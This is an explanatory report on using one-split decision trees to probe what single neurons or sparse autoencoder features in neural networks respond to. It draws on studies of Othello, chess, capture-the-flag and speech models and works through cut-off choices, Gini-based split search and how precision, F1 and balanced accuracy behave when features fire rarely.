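# One-split decision trees as probes of what a neural network feature tracks

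## What a one-split tree is and why it is used on neural networks

A one-split tree is a classifier that compares one variable with one threshold and predicts "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Machine-learning researchers have studied these trees, the smallest kind of decision tree, since the early 1990s. More recently, researchers have fitted them to activations inside neural networks to find out what a single unit responds to. The result is a short rule, such as "this neuron is active whenever a teammate holds the flag", and a score for how well the rule fits.

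### Features, descriptors and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. It takes a value on every input, so one can record its values over many inputs and look for a pattern. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the word only for positions just after a layer has applied a nonlinear function to each number separately. That function breaks a symmetry that exists where a layer's output comes from linear steps alone. There, one could rotate the whole list and expect the network to work as before, so there is no reason for a single position to mean anything by itself.

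Even then, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so some properties have to share neurons. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations and has its own activation on every input. The hope is that each entry tracks only one thing. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied a sparse autoencoder to each layer of a small network trained on the board game Othello. The network's activations were lists of 128 numbers, and the dictionary had 8,192 entries, of which 23 to 45 were active on average in the first five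 of the six layers.

A feature is a single unit inside a network, either a neuron or a learned direction of this kind. It fires on an input when its activation is above a chosen cut-off. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sets the cut-off for neurons in another Othello network at a tenth of each neuron's highest activation.

Researchers compare a network's features with descriptors, which are properties of the input that people can state and compute. Many descriptors are easy to write for board games, because a few lines of code can check whether a property holds. *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines about a thousand of them, from "Is one of my knights on F3?" to whether any piece is pinned. Ordinary text is harder. For example, nobody has a program that decides with certainty whether a paragraph is sarcastic.

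To build a probe, a researcher usually collects inputs, labels each one with the value of a descriptor, records the network's activations, and trains a simple model to predict the label from the activations. If the model succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the activations carry information about the descriptor. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) contrasts probes, which need labels for the classes of interest, with sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. Several of the papers use "feature" for the property of the input, which this report calls a descriptor.

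### The rule and its origins

A decision tree predicts by a chain of tests. Each test sends a case down one of two branches, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the prediction. In a tree of depth one the chain has a single link:

*if x > t, predict yes; otherwise predict no.*

Here x is one of the variables in the data, and t is a numerical threshold. The two answers can also be swapped. Fitting the tree means choosing the variable, the threshold and the direction, usually to make the two leaves as pure as possible. A common measure of purity is the Gini impurity, which equals 2p(1 − p) for a leaf with a share p of positives. It is zero when the leaf holds only one kind of case and one half when the leaf is evenly mixed.

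Researchers fit this rule to networks in two directions. If they have a concept and want to find its unit, they can predict a descriptor from the activations. The fitted tree then picks out a neuron, as in "if neuron 12 is above 0.4, the teammate has the flag". If they have thousands of unexplained units and want names for them, they can use the descriptors to predict whether a given feature fires. The tree then picks out a description, as in "if square 8 is still unplayed, the feature fires".

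The one-split tree is older than either use. Iba and Langley (1992), in *Induction of One-Level Decision Trees*, gave it its other name, the decision stump, and derived its expected average accuracy when a single attribute defines the concept. They based their predictions on the number of training cases, the number of irrelevant attributes, the amount of noise, and the distributions of classes and attributes, then compared them with experiments. Two of those quantities matter a good deal for neural networks, where a researcher may search hundreds of irrelevant units for one relevant one.

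A year later, Holte (1993) reported a more surprising result in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. Across 16 datasets, rules based on one attribute were on average only 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the full decision trees of C4, then a leading learning program. Two datasets accounted for much of that gap, and on the other 14 it was 3.1 points. Holte trained on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested on the rest, repeated this 25 times, and averaged the results.

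On a dataset labelled CH, one of the two bad cases, the simple rule reached 67.6% and the full tree 99.2%. Selecting a different rule would have helped little, because Holte found that the best test score among all the one-attribute rules the program had built was only 69.2%. The class in CH evidently depends on attributes in combination. A single attribute therefore often predicts nearly as well as a full tree but sometimes does far worse, and one has to fit the larger model to find out which.

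Holte's rules differed slightly from the trees described above. The program, 1R, chose among attributes by their error rate on the training data. Two-leaf trees are even weaker than its rules, which could have one leaf for each value of a categorical attribute or for each of several intervals of a numerical one. The largest rule had nine leaves.

### Capture the flag

Thresholds on single neurons were known to be informative before anyone fitted a tree to find them. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reports that one unit in a language model trained on reviews tracked the sentiment of the text. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% test accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

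Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such units into a procedure. They studied agents at the company DeepMind that played capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In this game, two teams try to carry the opposing flag back to their own base, and a player tagged by an opponent respawns, which means returning to base after a delay. The agents received only the pixels on their screen and the game's points, and they learned by trial and reward over roughly 450,000 games without being told what a flag was. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents' internal state nevertheless kept track of the game in terms that a human player would recognise.

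To find the neuron most selective for a given game state, the researchers recorded 100 episodes of an agent playing against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of middling skill. Each episode lasted five minutes, or 4,500 steps, for a total of 450,000 steps. For every step, they had the activations of the agent's hidden units and a yes-or-no label for the game state. They then fitted a decision tree of depth one by the Gini criterion, with all the hidden activations as candidate variables. Such a tree splits on only one variable, so fitting it selects a single neuron. If the tree's accuracy over all the steps exceeded 97%, they called the neuron "distinctly selective".

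The main agent had four such neurons. An agent trained by a simpler method, self-play with hand-set rewards, had two. Jaderberg and colleagues name states such as whether an opponent holds the agent's flag and whether the agent's teammate holds the opponents' flag. They describe the neuron for the second state as active if and only if that state holds. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account for general readers, also shows a neuron selective for the agent's own respawning.

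These findings are striking for agents that learned from pixels, but they should be read with some care. The game shows flag status on the screen, so a neuron that follows the flag may sometimes be following an indicator in the display. The researchers' analysis of one such neuron partly supports this: the neuron depended at first on the sight of the opponent carrying the flag, and then on the on-screen information once that opponent had been tagged. The 97% threshold is also less strict than it looks, because a tree that always predicts "no" would pass it for any state that holds on fewer than 3% of steps. The description of the procedure doesn't mention held-out episodes either, but this is probably a smaller problem because the rule is so simple and there are so many steps.

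The same paper also reports a broader analysis using linear probes. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of all the hidden units with a threshold. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 descriptors. They scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. For the state in which both flags have been dropped away from their bases, a probe of the main agent scored 91% and a probe of the self-play agent scored 70%.

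| | Linear probe | One-split tree |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the fitted rule | All hidden units, weighted | One hidden unit |
| Data | 4.5 million game situations | 450,000 steps |
| Score | Area under the curve, cross-validated by episode | Accuracy over the recorded steps |
| Bar for a positive finding | "Sufficient accuracy", with no fixed figure | Above 97% |
| What success indicates | The state is readable from the hidden units taken together | The state is readable from a single unit |

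The two scores are on different scales, so a 91 in one column cannot be compared with a 97 in the other. The scope of the findings can be compared. The agent's hidden state contained information about a wide range of descriptors, but only a handful of game states had a dedicated neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues later trained linear probes that could use at most k neurons, for more than 100 descriptors in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When k = 1, the probe has the same form as a one-split tree. It computes w·a + b from a neuron's activation a and predicts "yes" when the result is positive, which for positive w is the rule "a > −b/w". The two methods differ only in how they pick the neuron and set the threshold.

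Zhang worked in the opposite direction, from descriptors to firing, and kept the shallowest tree that predicted a feature almost perfectly. For some features one split was enough. One sparse autoencoder feature in the first layer fires for as long as nobody has played on square 8 and stops at the move that fills it, and a tree of depth one captures this with an F1 score of 1.000. (F1 combines two things: how many of the tree's positive calls are right, and how many of the true positives it finds.)

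### The case for so weak a probe

A one-split tree is one of the least capable classifiers available, and a larger one would nearly always score higher. Researchers use it mainly because a capable probe can do the work that they mean to credit to the network. OthelloGPT, the network in several of these studies, receives a game as a list of moves. Anyone who knows the rules can replay those moves to find the position of every disc. A large enough probe could learn to do the same, and would then report the board correctly from the moves alone. Its success would show that the information was present in the moves, but not whether the network had worked out the board.

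A single threshold on a single neuron cannot replay a game or even add two neurons together. If it separates full squares from empty ones, earlier computation has already brought the relevant information into one number. Gurnee and colleagues make a related argument that the low capacity of sparse probes keeps them from memorising patterns that merely accompany the descriptor. They also regard a sparse probe as a more reliable sign that later layers use the information. That seems harder to accept, since a threshold fits a neuron just as well when no later layer uses its output. Even with such a simple probe, the best of several thousand candidate units may fit well by chance, so researchers also run control tasks, in which they fit the same probe to meaningless labels.

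The argument changes when the tree uses descriptors to predict whether a feature fires. The tree is still weak, but the descriptor it splits on can be complex. "There is a pinned piece on the board" counts as one split, although the code that computes it has to work through the lines of attack on the king. A one-split tree that uses such a descriptor is a short explanation only for a reader who already knows what a pin is.

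The second advantage of a one-split tree is that it is easy to read. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) argues that a tree can explain any classification by a short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input. A one-split tree needs only one decision. The same paper notes that nodes far down a larger tree tend to overfit because only a small fraction of the training data reaches them. A one-split tree avoids this problem because its only test is fitted to all the training data.

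Trees also don't need their variables scaled. A split depends only on the order of the values, so multiplying a unit's activations by 100 multiplies the threshold by 100 and leaves the same cases on each side. This is useful because the range of activations varies widely between units. A logistic regression that penalises large weights favours units with large activations, unless the researcher first puts all the units on a common scale.

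Finally, a computer can quickly find the exact best one-split tree by trying every option. A brute-force search for the best three neurons out of 512 has to examine about 22 million combinations. A search for the best single neuron has only 512 candidates, and a computer can try every useful threshold on each. With yes-or-no descriptors, it only has to count how often the descriptor and the firing coincide. Zhang fitted trees, most of them deeper than one split, to some 6,900 sparse autoencoder features, with about 700 descriptors available for each. Checking every pair for a one-split rule would require fewer than five million small tables of counts, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

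### What a failed fit leaves open

Because a one-split tree is weak, a poor score does not show that the information is absent. Jaderberg and colleagues found that after about 45,000 training games, the capture-the-flag agents already encoded the fact that a teammate held the flag, but this information was spread over many units. A single neuron carried it only at around 200,000 games. A one-split tree fitted to the earlier agent would have missed it.

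Trained language models spread some information across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers each respond to a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and that the network represents a compound such as "social security" by combining several of these neurons. A few of them together can detect the phrase well even though each one detects it poorly alone.

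A network can also encode information in a form that differs from the researcher's descriptor. Zhang trained linear probes to read the Othello board using two sets of labels. Accuracy at the best layer was 98.0% with "mine", "opponent's" and "empty", defined from the point of view of the player to move, but 75.5% with "black", "white" and "empty". A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and which player is to move, and Zhang found features in the first layer that indicate the current player, so the network had both pieces of information. The linear probe could not combine them because "mine" switches between black and white every turn, and a weighted sum cannot express that switch. A one-split tree is weaker than a linear probe and has the same limitation, along with several others.

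When a one-split tree on activations fails, it helps to fit a linear probe to the same labels. If the linear probe does well, the information is there, spread over several units. If both do badly, the network may lack the information or may hold it in a form that neither probe can read, and the two scores are not enough to determine which.

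## Setting up and fitting the tree

A one-split tree takes only a few lines of code to fit. Its score depends mostly on the researcher's earlier decisions about what the tree should predict, which activations count as firing, which descriptors to include, and which inputs to keep for testing.

### What the tree predicts

The tree can predict either a descriptor from the activations or a feature's firing from the descriptors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls the first task "classification" and the second "simulation".

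The two searches can disagree. Suppose one feature in a chess network detects pinned pieces better than any other feature does, but detects checks even better than it detects pinned pieces. A search that starts from the descriptor "a piece is pinned" returns this feature, while a search that starts from the feature returns "check". Both searches also return the best match even when it is poor.

The choice also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 inputs. Descriptor A is true on 250 inputs, and the feature fires on 180 of them. Descriptor B is true on 1,000 inputs, including all 200 on which the feature fires.

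The rule "the feature fires when A is true" predicts firing on 250 inputs. The feature fires on 180 of these, so the rule's precision is 180/250, or 0.72. The feature fires on 200 inputs in total, so the rule's recall is 180/200, or 0.90. The reverse rule, "A is true when the feature fires", has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72, because A is true on 180 of the 200 firing inputs and on 250 inputs in total.

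Precision and recall also swap for any other yes-or-no descriptor when the rule is reversed. Let n be the number of inputs on which the feature fires and the descriptor is true. Precision is n divided by the number of positive predictions, and recall is n divided by the number of positive labels. Reversing the rule swaps these divisors without changing n. F1 stays the same because it equals 2n divided by the sum of the divisors.

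| | Predicting firing from the descriptor | Predicting the descriptor from firing | F1 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor A | Precision 0.72, recall 0.90 | Precision 0.90, recall 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Descriptor B | Precision 0.20, recall 1.00 | Precision 1.00, recall 0.20 | 0.33 |

Readers therefore can't interpret a reported precision without knowing what the rule predicted. Published work uses both framings, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that this has led to conflicting definitions. In their example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Using the explanation "animal" to predict the neuron's firing gives a precision of 0.5, because only three of the six animals are pets, while using the firing to predict "animal" gives a precision of 1.

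Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, predict descriptors from whether a feature fires. They call a feature "high precision" for a fact about a chess or Othello board if its precision is at least 0.95. *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* explains this as meaning that if the feature is active, the square is in the stated condition. The post calls the 95% figure arbitrary and does not require high recall. Earlier work on Othello required both high precision and high recall, and found matching features for only 33 of the 192 possible square states.

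By this standard, the feature in the example is high precision for B, at 1.00, but not for A, at 0.90, even though A is a much closer match. The standard favours broad descriptors, and one that is true of every input would score 1.00 with every feature. This makes it a poor way to choose a name for a feature, but it suited Karvonen and colleagues, who wanted to reconstruct the board from the active features and so needed to know what they could safely conclude when a feature fired.

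### Choosing the firing cut-off

Fitting the tree sets the threshold on the feature when the input variables are raw activations. If the tree instead predicts whether the feature fires, the researcher has to choose a cut-off for firing before fitting, and researchers have not agreed on one.

The simplest cut-off is zero. A sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features at exactly zero on any given input, so this cut-off already selects a small set. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, uses this cut-off and keeps only features that are above zero on more than 320 image patches.

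The drawback is that weak activations may mean very little. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation grows with the similarity between the input vector and the feature's direction. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) concludes from this that a small activation probably means the feature has not detected anything, and recommends an activation threshold.

That threshold usually has to be relative to each feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) recorded each feature's highest activation over 17.5 million tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that a language model reads) and found that these maxima varied widely. One feature might never reach a fixed value that another exceeds almost all the time. The paper therefore counts a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. The 10% cut-off for Othello neurons follows the same logic.

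There is some evidence that low relative cut-offs work best. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values, from zero to 0.9 of the maximum, and the best was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2. These results come from board games, and the best value could differ elsewhere. A relative cut-off also depends on the most extreme input, so adding one unusual document to the data can raise it.

Other studies set the cut-off from a distribution of activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) pools the positive activations of all features in a sparse autoencoder and uses their median for every feature. This is again a fixed value, so a feature whose activations all fall below it would never fire. Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a top share of each neuron's activations as firing, such as the top 5%, and typically pick the share that works best on a small validation set of neurons. Using the same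 share for every neuron makes their firing rates equal, which is awkward if some features are naturally much rarer than others.

Otsu's method chooses a cut-off that separates low activations from high ones. For a cut-off t, let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of inputs below and above t, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean activations of the two groups. The method tries every t and keeps the one that maximises the between-class variance, π₀π₁(μ₀ − μ₁)². *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes Otsu's method as one of three ways to turn continuous values into zeros and ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* applies it to regression trees, which predict the activation itself, to decide which leaves count as "on".

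The choice of cut-off can greatly change which inputs count as "on". Suppose a feature's activation is zero on 9,800 inputs, 1.5 on 100 inputs and 10 on another 100. The feature fires on 200 inputs with a cut-off at zero or at 10% of the maximum, but on only 100 with a cut-off at 20%. Otsu's method also gives 100, because the between-class variance is higher when the weak activations count as "off" (0.99) than when they count as "on" (0.65). A top-5% rule doesn't work here, since only 2% of the inputs activate the feature at all.

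If the weak and strong activations follow different descriptors, the best tree will depend on the cut-off. Fitting the tree at two or three cut-offs is quick and shows whether the chosen descriptor changes.

### Choosing descriptors and dividing the data

A tree can split only on descriptors in the researcher's list. For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues use 128 descriptors, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each of the 64 squares. No single split on these could describe Zhang's feature that fires until someone plays on square 8, because the list has no descriptor for "empty", and expressing it as "not black and not white" takes two splits. So even when a feature tracks something simple, its best score can be low because the list lacks the right descriptor. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses a larger list of 320 descriptors: three states for each square,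 which move came last, and which discs that move flipped.

The labels can come from a program, from people, from another model, or from the way the inputs were made. The last source needs particular care. A researcher might generate pictures with the prompt "dog", label them as dogs, and label an existing set of pictures as "not dog". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the existing pictures will contain dogs. If a feature correctly fires on those pictures, the firings count as errors. These errors lower precision when the tree predicts the descriptor from firing, and recall when it predicts firing from the descriptor.

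One also has to decide what counts as a single input. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT, which process speech at 50 frames a second. They measured how often each feature was active by frame and by recording, counting a feature as active in a recording if it fired on at least one frame. In the layers they examined this way, most features fired on fewer than 10% of frames, while the frequencies by recording ran from zero to 100%. The base rate of a descriptor such as "someone laughs" also depends on the unit, so scores by frame and by recording are hard to compare.

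Next, the researcher sets some data aside for testing. Inputs from one source tend to resemble one another. For example, successive positions in an Othello game share most of their discs, and two frames of a recording share a speaker and a room. If the researcher shuffles the inputs before dividing them, the test set will contain near-copies of training cases, and the test score will be too high. The researcher should instead keep each game, document, molecule or recording whole when dividing the data. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for features that match a visual concept, holds out 20% of the concept's images, so that patches of one image never appear in both sets. Karvonen and colleagues identify high-precision features on 1,000 games and test them on 1,000 others.

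The right unit for splitting the data depends on how far the result should generalise. In an experiment with spoken letters, Aparin and colleagues divided the recordings so that all five speakers appeared in both the training and test data. Their test therefore measured performance on new recordings of familiar voices. Testing whether a feature works for an unfamiliar voice would require excluding all of some speakers' recordings from the training data.

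Grouping the data by game also shows how much independent evidence there is. The 200 firing inputs in the example could come from 150 different games or from four. If they come from four, any descriptor that holds for long stretches of those games will fit well, and a random fifth of the games may contain no firing inputs. In that case, the researcher should collect more games before fitting anything.

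The researcher should estimate every quantity from the training set alone, including the maximum used to set a relative cut-off. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, for example, takes each neuron's maximum over the training set.

### Searching for the best split

With the labels and the training data fixed, the search runs as follows.

1. Take one variable and sort the inputs by its value.
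2. Place a threshold between the two lowest distinct values, and count the positives and negatives on each side.
3. Compute the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), of each side, and average the two, weighting each by its number of inputs.
4. Move the threshold to the next gap and repeat until there are no gaps left. Then do the same for every other variable.
5. Keep the variable and threshold with the lowest weighted impurity, and label each leaf with its majority class.

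Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, set out this procedure formally and illustrate it with nine job applicants, whose test scores are 0 to 3 and 5 to 9. The employer rejected the applicants who scored 3 or less and the one who scored 8, and accepted the rest. Meyer and colleagues multiply each leaf's impurity by its number of cases and add the results, which ranks the splits in the same order as the weighted average. Splitting at "3 or less" puts four rejected applicants on one side, with an impurity of zero, and four accepted applicants and one rejected applicant on the other, with an impurity of 0.32. The total is 4 × 0 + 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, compared with 2.67 for splitting at "2 or less" and 3.10 for splitting at "5 or less".

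Nobody scored 4, so "3 or less" and "4 or less" divide the applicants in the same way, and the implementation by Meyer and colleagues treats them as one split. When different splits have the same loss, their algorithm chooses one arbitrarily. In a probe, such a tie means that two descriptors explain the feature equally well on the training data, so a careful researcher reports both.

Sorting N inputs by one variable takes time proportional to N log N. After that, moving the threshold past one input changes the counts on each side by one, so checking every threshold takes about N more steps. For d variables, the total time grows as d × N log N. A researcher looking for the best feature for each of a thousand descriptors can sort each feature's activations once and reuse the order. Yes-or-no descriptors need no sorting, because each allows only one split.

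Appel, Burgos-Artizzu and Perona (2016), in *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class*, count the candidate trees when the search uses a fixed number of thresholds. With d variables, T thresholds for each and two possible directions, there are d × T × 2 one-split trees. T never needs to exceed the number of training examples, and they found that about 200 evenly spaced thresholds gave the highest accuracy in practice. This left them with roughly a million trees to check. They count (d × T × 2)^D trees of depth D, so a complete search at depth two would involve about a trillion. Larger trees are therefore usually grown one split at a time, which does not guarantee the best possible tree. The Gini criterion halves the number of one-split candidates, because the majority labels determine the direction.

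### The running example

Of the 10,000 inputs, 2% are positive, so the Gini impurity before any split is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392. The table shows the results when the tree predicts firing from A or from B.

| | A true | A false | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 250 | 9,750 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Inputs on which the feature fires | 180 | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| Share firing | 72% | 0.2% | 20% | 0% |
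| Gini impurity of the leaf | 0.4032 | 0.0041 | 0.3200 | 0 |
| Share of all inputs | 2.5% | 97.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Majority label | On | Off | Off | Off |

For A, the weighted impurity is 0.025 × 0.4032 + 0.975 × 0.0041, or about 0.0141. For B, it is 0.10 × 0.32 + 0.90 × 0, or 0.0320. A removes 64% of the original impurity, compared with 18% for B, so the tree splits on A. It predicts "on" when A is true and "off" otherwise, with the precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.90 calculated earlier.

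Now suppose that A is missing from the list and the search picks B. The split is still informative. One leaf holds 90% of the inputs, and the feature fires on none of them. In the other leaf it fires on 20%, compared with 2% overall. But 20% is a minority, so both leaves get the label "off" and the tree makes no positive calls. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Some software prints 0 for precision in this case, which a reader could easily take to mean that the tree made positive calls and got them all wrong.

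The majority rule labels a leaf "on" only if the feature fires on more than half of its inputs, so the tree's training precision is either above 0.5 or undefined. In the example, the feature fires on only 200 inputs, so a descriptor that is true on 400 or more cannot produce an "on" leaf where it is true. A table of precisions from majority-labelled trees therefore leaves out broad descriptors, including those that are always true when the feature fires.

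Precision and recall can also fail to swap here, since they swap only between a rule and its exact reverse. If the tree predicts B from firing, B is true on all 200 inputs in the firing leaf, so the majority label there is "yes" and the precision is 1.00. In the other direction, the same feature and descriptor give an undefined precision.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of positives in each leaf alongside its label. For B, reporting 20% and 0% shows what the split achieved. Another remedy is to label the leaf with the higher share "on" even when most of its inputs are negative, which gives B the precision of 0.20 and recall of 1.00 in the first table. Giving firing inputs more weight in the fit can also change that leaf's label to "on", but it changes what the scores mean.

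### Choosing by F1 in practice

Many studies of sparse autoencoders choose the feature and threshold with the highest F1 instead of using Gini impurity. Karvonen and colleagues do this for each descriptor, average the best scores, and call the result coverage. A sparse autoencoder has a coverage of 1 if every descriptor has a feature that matches it perfectly. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same measure with 768 descriptors, one for each of the 12 kinds of chess piece on each of the 64 squares.

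The resulting rule still has one variable and one threshold, but it always predicts "yes" when the activation is above the threshold, even if positives are a minority in that leaf. This means the search cannot detect a feature that is active exactly when the descriptor is false. A tree fitted by Gini impurity would find such a feature, because either of its leaves can be labelled "yes".

Aparin and colleagues used this kind of search to label features in speech models. Each of their sparse autoencoders had 6,144 features, and the labels came from collections of speech and everyday sounds. For a label such as "laughter", they took every feature active on samples with that label and computed its F1 score at thresholds 0.1 apart, from the feature's lowest activation to its highest. They counted a feature as a match if its score exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

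The search found features for laughter, sighing and sneezing in several layers of both models. It found matches for whispering in the first five layers of HuBERT, and a feature in the fourth layer reached an F1 of 0.6. It did not reliably find features for breathing or animal sounds.

The bar of 0.5 is fairly low. F1 exceeds 0.5 when false positives and missed cases together number fewer than twice the correct positive calls. If the whispering feature's precision and recall are equal, both are 0.6, so four in ten of its positive calls are wrong. A feature that never fires without whispering but misses more than half of it, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.43, would have the same F1. In the running example, A would pass this test at 0.80 and B would fail at 0.33.

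The procedure also doesn't test the matches on new recordings, even though it picks the best of several thresholds for each of thousands of features. This selection may partly explain the scores of some of the weaker matches.

Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models encode breathing and animal sounds in a distributed way, across many features. That is possible, but "animal sounds" is also a broad label. A feature that fires only on birdsong could have perfect precision for that label and still fall short, because F1 cannot exceed 0.5 when recall is one third or less. Their automatic captioning found a feature for "birds chirping", which was not among the labels. A search with narrower labels, such as "bird" and "dog", would help decide between the two explanations.

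They also labelled features with phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, using a different criterion. They gave a feature a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. This requires precision above 0.5, with the feature's firing as the predictor, but sets no minimum recall. Many features can therefore share a phoneme, each covering part of its occurrences, whereas the F1 criterion is used to find one feature that covers the whole label.

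### What a threshold says about a graded feature

So far the descriptors have been yes-or-no properties. With a continuous descriptor, such as a molecule's weight, fitting the tree also sets a threshold, which may not match any boundary inside the network.

Suppose a feature in a chemistry model has an activation of zero for molecules up to a weight of 200. Above that, its activation rises by 1 for every 10 units of weight, reaching 40 for the heaviest molecule, at 600. If the researcher counts any activation above zero as firing, the tree splits at a weight of 200. It splits at 240 if the cut-off is 10% of the maximum activation, and at 280 if the cut-off is 20%. All three trees fit perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00.

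Each threshold marks the weight at which the activation crosses the researcher's cut-off. It does not show that the network treats molecules of 239 and 241 differently, and the score does not show that the activation keeps rising up to 600. Fitting the tree at several cut-offs is a quick way to check whether the activation jumps at the threshold. It probably does if the threshold stays in place, but if the threshold moves steadily, as it does here, the feature is graded. Plotting the average activation against weight shows this more directly. It also reveals features that fire only within a band of weights, which no single threshold can capture.

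The exact threshold is not very meaningful, because any threshold between two neighbouring values in the data gives the same split. If the training set has molecules that weigh 238 and 251 and none in between, a printed threshold of 244.5 is just the midpoint of the gap.

A yes-or-no descriptor also leaves open why a feature activates as strongly as it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that showing a feature is active if and only if a concept is present is not enough. One must also explain the strength of the activation or claim that it does not matter. The paper tests the second option by putting a step function at every unit of its specially trained models, so that each unit can take only two values, and measuring how well the models still perform. They often still performed well, though the results were noisy. An on-or-off description may be enough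 for those tasks, but one cannot assume the same of other networks.

There is evidence that activation strength often matters. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that many sparse autoencoder features are interpretable only at high activations. They trained autoencoders whose features could only be zero or one. These features were easier to interpret, but the autoencoders reproduced the network's activations less accurately, and more features were active on a very large share of inputs without any clear meaning. When they adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features fire, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better than binary ones.

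Oikarinen and colleagues found a related drawback of using a cut-off when they tested ways of scoring explanations on neurons whose true meaning was known. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation, which uses the full range of activations, reached 0.88, while F1, which needs a cut-off, reached 0.81. They suggest that F1 likely did worse because a cut-off discards useful information and because it is hard to find one that suits every neuron.

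A researcher who wants to keep the gradation can fit a one-split regression tree, which predicts the average activation on each side of the threshold. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in activation that the prediction accounts for. R² can be high even when the activation has no step. If the molecules in the example were spread evenly between 200 and 600, a single split at 400 would give an R² of 0.75, although the activation rises in a straight line.

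## Reading the score when features are rare

Most features are inactive on most inputs, so a tree can be right nearly all the time by always predicting "off". A score of 0.99 may therefore mean very little. To interpret it, readers need to know how often the feature fires and how inactive inputs count toward the score.

### Scores from four counts

All the usual scores come from four counts. For the rule "the feature fires when A is true", the true positives (TP) are the 180 inputs on which A is true and the feature fires. The false positives (FP) are the 70 on which A is true but the feature does not fire. The false negatives (FN) are the 20 on which A is false but the feature fires, and the true negatives (TN) are the remaining 9,730.

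| Score | Formula | Fires when A is true | Fires when B is true | Always "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 0.991 | 0.920 | 0.980 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.72 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 |
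| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.500 |

The rule based on A has an accuracy of 0.991, but always answering "off" already reaches 0.980. Counting errors gives a better idea of what A adds. The rule based on A makes 90 errors, 55% fewer than the 200 made by always answering "off". The rule based on B makes 800 errors, so it is less accurate than always answering "off", even though B is true every time the feature fires.

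For the same reason, a tree that always answers "no" can meet the 97% accuracy bar in the capture-the-flag study when a state is true only 3% of the time. When a state is true half the time, a tree with 97% accuracy has removed 94% of the errors that a constant answer would make. Fitted trees can also give constant answers. For example, the majority-labelled tree that splits on B gives the same answer on both branches, and its accuracy is 0.98.

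Balanced accuracy is a common correction. It averages the accuracy on firing inputs and the accuracy on silent inputs, so a constant answer gets 0.5 however rare the feature is. This is the same as averaging recall over the two classes, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) notes that such an average does not depend on how common each class is. In the example, however, balanced accuracy ranks B above A. B's 800 false positives are only 8% of the silent inputs, so they lower its score by only four points. Someone who wants a name for the feature would care more that the feature is silent on four fifths of the inputs where B is true. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve has the same drawback, since for a single yes-or-no descriptor it equals balanced accuracy.

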